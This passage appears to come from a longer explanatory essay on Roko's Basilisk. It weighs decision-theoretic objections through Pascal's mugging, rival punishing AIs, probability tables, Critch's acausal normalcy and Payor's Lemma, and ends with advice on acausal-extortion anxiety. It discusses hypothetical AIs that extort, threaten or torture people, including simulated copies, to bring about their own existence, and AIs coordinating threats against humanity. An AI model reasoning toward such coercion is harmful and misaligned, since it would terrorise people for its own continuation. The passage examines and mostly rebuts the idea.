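Simulating people doesn't explain why the Basilisk would punish them either. A simulated donor's money pays for nothing, and the AI running the simulation already exists. An optimising AI still gains from punishing the copies only if the original people's choices depended on whether it would do so. It might also bluff by running the simulations but stopping them before the punishment.

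### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Pascal's wager, the usual comparison for the Basilisk, relies on an infinite reward. Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Bostrom developed in 2009, replaces the infinite reward with an enormous but finite one. Miller and colleagues give the example of a stranger who tells a paperclip AI that he controls the universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a few resources. If the AI thinks there is a 10^-12 chance that he is telling the truth, and the threatened loss is 10^15 times what he asks for, handing over the resources avoids an expected loss 1,000 times as large as what the AI gives up.

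Calculations like this can make an agent easy to exploit, because anyone can invent a larger threat. An AI might protect itself by changing its goals, as it might against ordinary blackmail. People can't change their goals this way, but they can distrust a calculation that favors obeying whoever makes the most extravagant claim. One participant in the 2026 discussion recommended relying on common sense when an abstract argument is hard to assess, since fear can make a conclusion seem more plausible than it is. The questioner replied that common sense may be unreliable about superintelligent AI, because human instincts did not evolve to deal with it.

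In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler traces the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments. She treats the expectation of a Singularity with a will of its own as an example of implicit religion, meaning beliefs that play a religious part in people's lives outside any recognised religion. She finds this notable because the communities involved are openly atheist, aim to perfect human rationality, and often mock religion. Her account may help explain why the story frightened people who would have laughed at a threat of hell. But an argument can resemble a religious one and still be sound, so the comparison with Pascal has to rest on the probabilities.

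### AIs that would punish the opposite choice

A standard objection to Pascal's wager is that another god might punish the people who took it. The xkcd strip of November 2014 made a similar joke about the Basilisk. In its hover text, the speaker is trying to create an AI that would torture forever anyone who hadn't mocked the people worried about the Basilisk. The fan-written explain xkcd page *AI-Box Experiment* suggests that this is the same Basilisk aimed at the opposite faction.

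It isn't quite the opposite, because someone could contribute to the Basilisk and make fun of it as well, and so escape both AIs. The objection needs an AI that would punish people for contributing. Let P be the chance of an AI that punishes non-contributors, and R the chance of one that punishes contributors. Suppose either punishment is a loss of h, contributing costs k, and one person's contribution has no noticeable effect on which AI gets built. Contributing then pays only if

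(P − R) × h > k

With k = 1 and h = 1,000,000, P has to exceed R by more than one in a million.

| P, per million | R, per million | Expected loss if she refuses | Expected loss if she contributes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Contribute |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | Refuse |
| 5,000 | 4,990 | 5,000 | 4,991 | Contribute |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,001 | Refuse |

In the last row she faces a thousand times as much danger as in the first, but contributing would not reduce it. Only the difference between P and R affects her choice, so a small error in either estimate can change the result. If she can't tell whether R is 4 or 6 per million when P is 5, she doesn't know whether contributing would make her safer. A commenter on the paperclip post complained more generally that all such arguments depend on the relative sizes of tiny probabilities that people have almost no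 evidence about.

### Do the probabilities cancel?

Participants in the 2026 discussion invented many rival AIs. One might punish people who failed to prevent the Basilisk, and another might give free ice cream to people who wasted time on the subject. One commenter thought it was crazy to pick any of these from an endless list. Another commenter put the number of possible trading partners at 10^100 or more, and concluded that even a moment's thought about one of them was a waste.

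The questioner replied that the possibilities are not equally likely. Most AIs with a goal would benefit from existing, so an AI has a reason to want help with its creation and no similar reason to hand out ice cream. A future AI on Earth would share a planet with the people it threatened and could learn about them from ordinary records, so those people would not be a random choice from 10^100 possible minds. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that every possibility cancels out.

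However, the user interstice pointed out that making one AI more likely makes another less likely. If AI A wants to exist, so does its rival B, which has a motive to discourage people from helping A. The effect on a donor depends on what the rivals would punish. Suppose there are ten possible AIs, each with a 1% chance of existing, and the punishment is a loss of 1,000.

| Whom each AI would punish | Expected loss if she helps none | Expected loss if she helps one |
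|---|---|---|
| Everyone who did not help it | 100 | 91 |
| Only people who helped a rival | 0 | 91 |

Both figures for helping one AI include her contribution of 1. Wanting to exist could motivate either policy, so she can't use that motive alone to decide whether to contribute.

The questioner suggested that the rival AIs might cooperate to threaten humanity, since most of them would rather exist than not. A slightly different AI might even regard itself as the same being. Interstice answered that if a donor can change the future AI only slightly, and it hardly cares about the change, it has no reason to threaten her. If it does care, the version her help would displace cares too. A group of AIs could still want superintelligence to arrive sooner, whichever of them it turned out to be. But they would need to agree on what donors should do, and some might care about human welfare and object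 to the threat.

An AI might also be hostile to contributors for ordinary reasons. People already punish those who help build instruments of torture, and an AI that shared human values might do the same. One participant had resolved to oppose any AI that sets out to make others suffer, and anyone who helps it. It would be hard to show that this attitude is rarer among future AIs than a willingness to punish non-contributors. So P and R probably don't cancel exactly, but it isn't clear which is larger, and an AI's wish to exist isn't enough to determine that.

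### What many agents would agree on

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that people who worry about a single threatening AI misunderstand acausal dealings. If distant agents can influence one another by reasoning about each other, there are probably many of them, and it makes more sense to ask what they would broadly agree on. He called this acausal normalcy.

Part of Critch's argument is about efficiency. Suppose 1,000 possible agents each have a 0.1% chance of existing. Doing something worth 10 to just one of them has an expected value of 0.01, while doing something worth 1 to all of them has an expected value of 1, a hundred times as much. Critch adds that agents can also settle on norms and refuse to deal with those who break them, so an agent that relied on threats might face something like an embargo.

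Reaching such an agreement by reasoning sounds circular, because each agent's conclusion depends on everyone else's. Critch answers with a short result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement that the agents keep a certain norm, and let □x mean that x can be proved. Suppose the agents will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of their keeping it would be enough to make them keep it. It follows that they do keep it:

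1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because anyone with a proof of x can add step 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the assumption about the agents.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because steps 1 to 4 are a proof of □x → x.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

No agent has to run an endless series of simulations of the others. But the proof works for any x, including a norm of punishing non-contributors, so it doesn't show that agents would settle on a kind norm. Critch can only guess which norms many different agents would accept. He thinks respect for boundaries is a good candidate, because living things and societies all depend on some separation between inside and outside, such as a cell membrane, skin or a national border. Asking for consent before entering someone's home seems to matter more than following this year's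 fashions, and he suspects that distant civilisations would agree. He left a full defence of this for later, and he did not expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically.

One commenter thought that the more powerful an agent is, the less it gains from cooperating, so the norms might mostly suit the powerful. The commenter also noted that powerful agents tend to want to exist, so cooperating with them might include helping to create them, though it was unclear which ones. This is close to the Basilisk's demand, but without the threat. Another commenter doubted that agents could do without simulations, because an agent that relies on proof can cooperate only with agents it can prove will cooperate in return, and there may not be many of them.

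The questioner of 2026 found the idea comforting but worried that the norms might not protect humans. People know that animals suffer but leave them out of agreements because animals can't argue their case. Superintelligent AIs might treat people similarly. The objection is serious because Critch's argument doesn't establish who belongs to the community whose norms he describes. But the comparison with animals gives less support to the Basilisk. A dog learns to avoid an electric fence by being shocked, which is ordinary cause and effect. If people understand too little to take part in acausal agreements, they may also understand too little for acausal threats to work on them.

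### Arguments and reassurance

Critch had heard that thinking about acausal trade had harmed some people's mental health, and he blamed the habit of concentrating on the worst possible trades. A Less Wrong moderator, replying to the post *Is acausal extortion possible?*, described a common type of first post by someone caught in an "anxiety loop", who finds a new worry after each reassurance. The moderator thought such people often do better to step back than to try to reason their way out. The poster admitted to being partly in this position but still wanted concrete arguments, and compared the advice to telling a depressed person to be happy. The moderator replied that a depressed person may stay depressed even after a friend disproves their reason for thinking life is bad.

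Raemon developed this advice in a 2023 post for anxious newcomers. About once a month, the moderators heard from a new user who was frightened of acausal extortion, and explanations rarely satisfied these users for long. Raemon asked them to consider whether they were responding to a real danger or had attached an existing anxiety to the subject. He reasoned that if acausal extortion is dangerous, thinking about it probably makes things worse, and if it isn't, worrying is a waste of time. This argument omits a possibility he had listed but considered unlikely, that further thought would reveal a useful precaution. He recommended sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the worry persisted, a therapist. One commenter added that the therapist wouldn't need to understand acausal trade.

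Raemon offered these as first guesses, and said he had not seen anyone who was very worried stop worrying. One reader, who had been thinking about the subject for about ten months, found it a bit more frightening after reading Critch's idea, which suggested that blackmailers could reason about people without simulating them. But Raemon knew roughly 100 people who took acausal trade seriously and were not worried about extortion, so understanding the theory evidently doesn't have to cause distress.

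The 2026 questioner asked for a single, reasonably clear argument that would end the worry however deeply someone had thought about it. The answers ranged from the difficulty of coordinating on an AI that extorts people to a flat refusal to negotiate with terrorists. None satisfied the questioner, who later wrote that people on Less Wrong agreed the Basilisk doesn't work on humans but didn't agree on why.

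Disagreement about the reasons doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong. If four independent objections each had a 30% chance of failing, and any one of them would defeat the threat if it held, the chance of all four failing would be less than 1%. The real objections overlap, so the chance could be higher. But no argument about the future can reduce it to zero, and someone who treats the punishment as infinitely bad will find any remaining chance unbearable.

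The questioner concluded that a rational person who had already thought deeply about the Basilisk would help speed up AI. This doesn't follow from a small remaining chance of punishment, because hurrying could also make other disasters more likely, including AIs that kill everyone, their builders included. One participant asked what harm the questioner would be willing to do to create such an AI. Someone who contributed out of fear would be helping to build the machine that threatened her and exposing other people to it.
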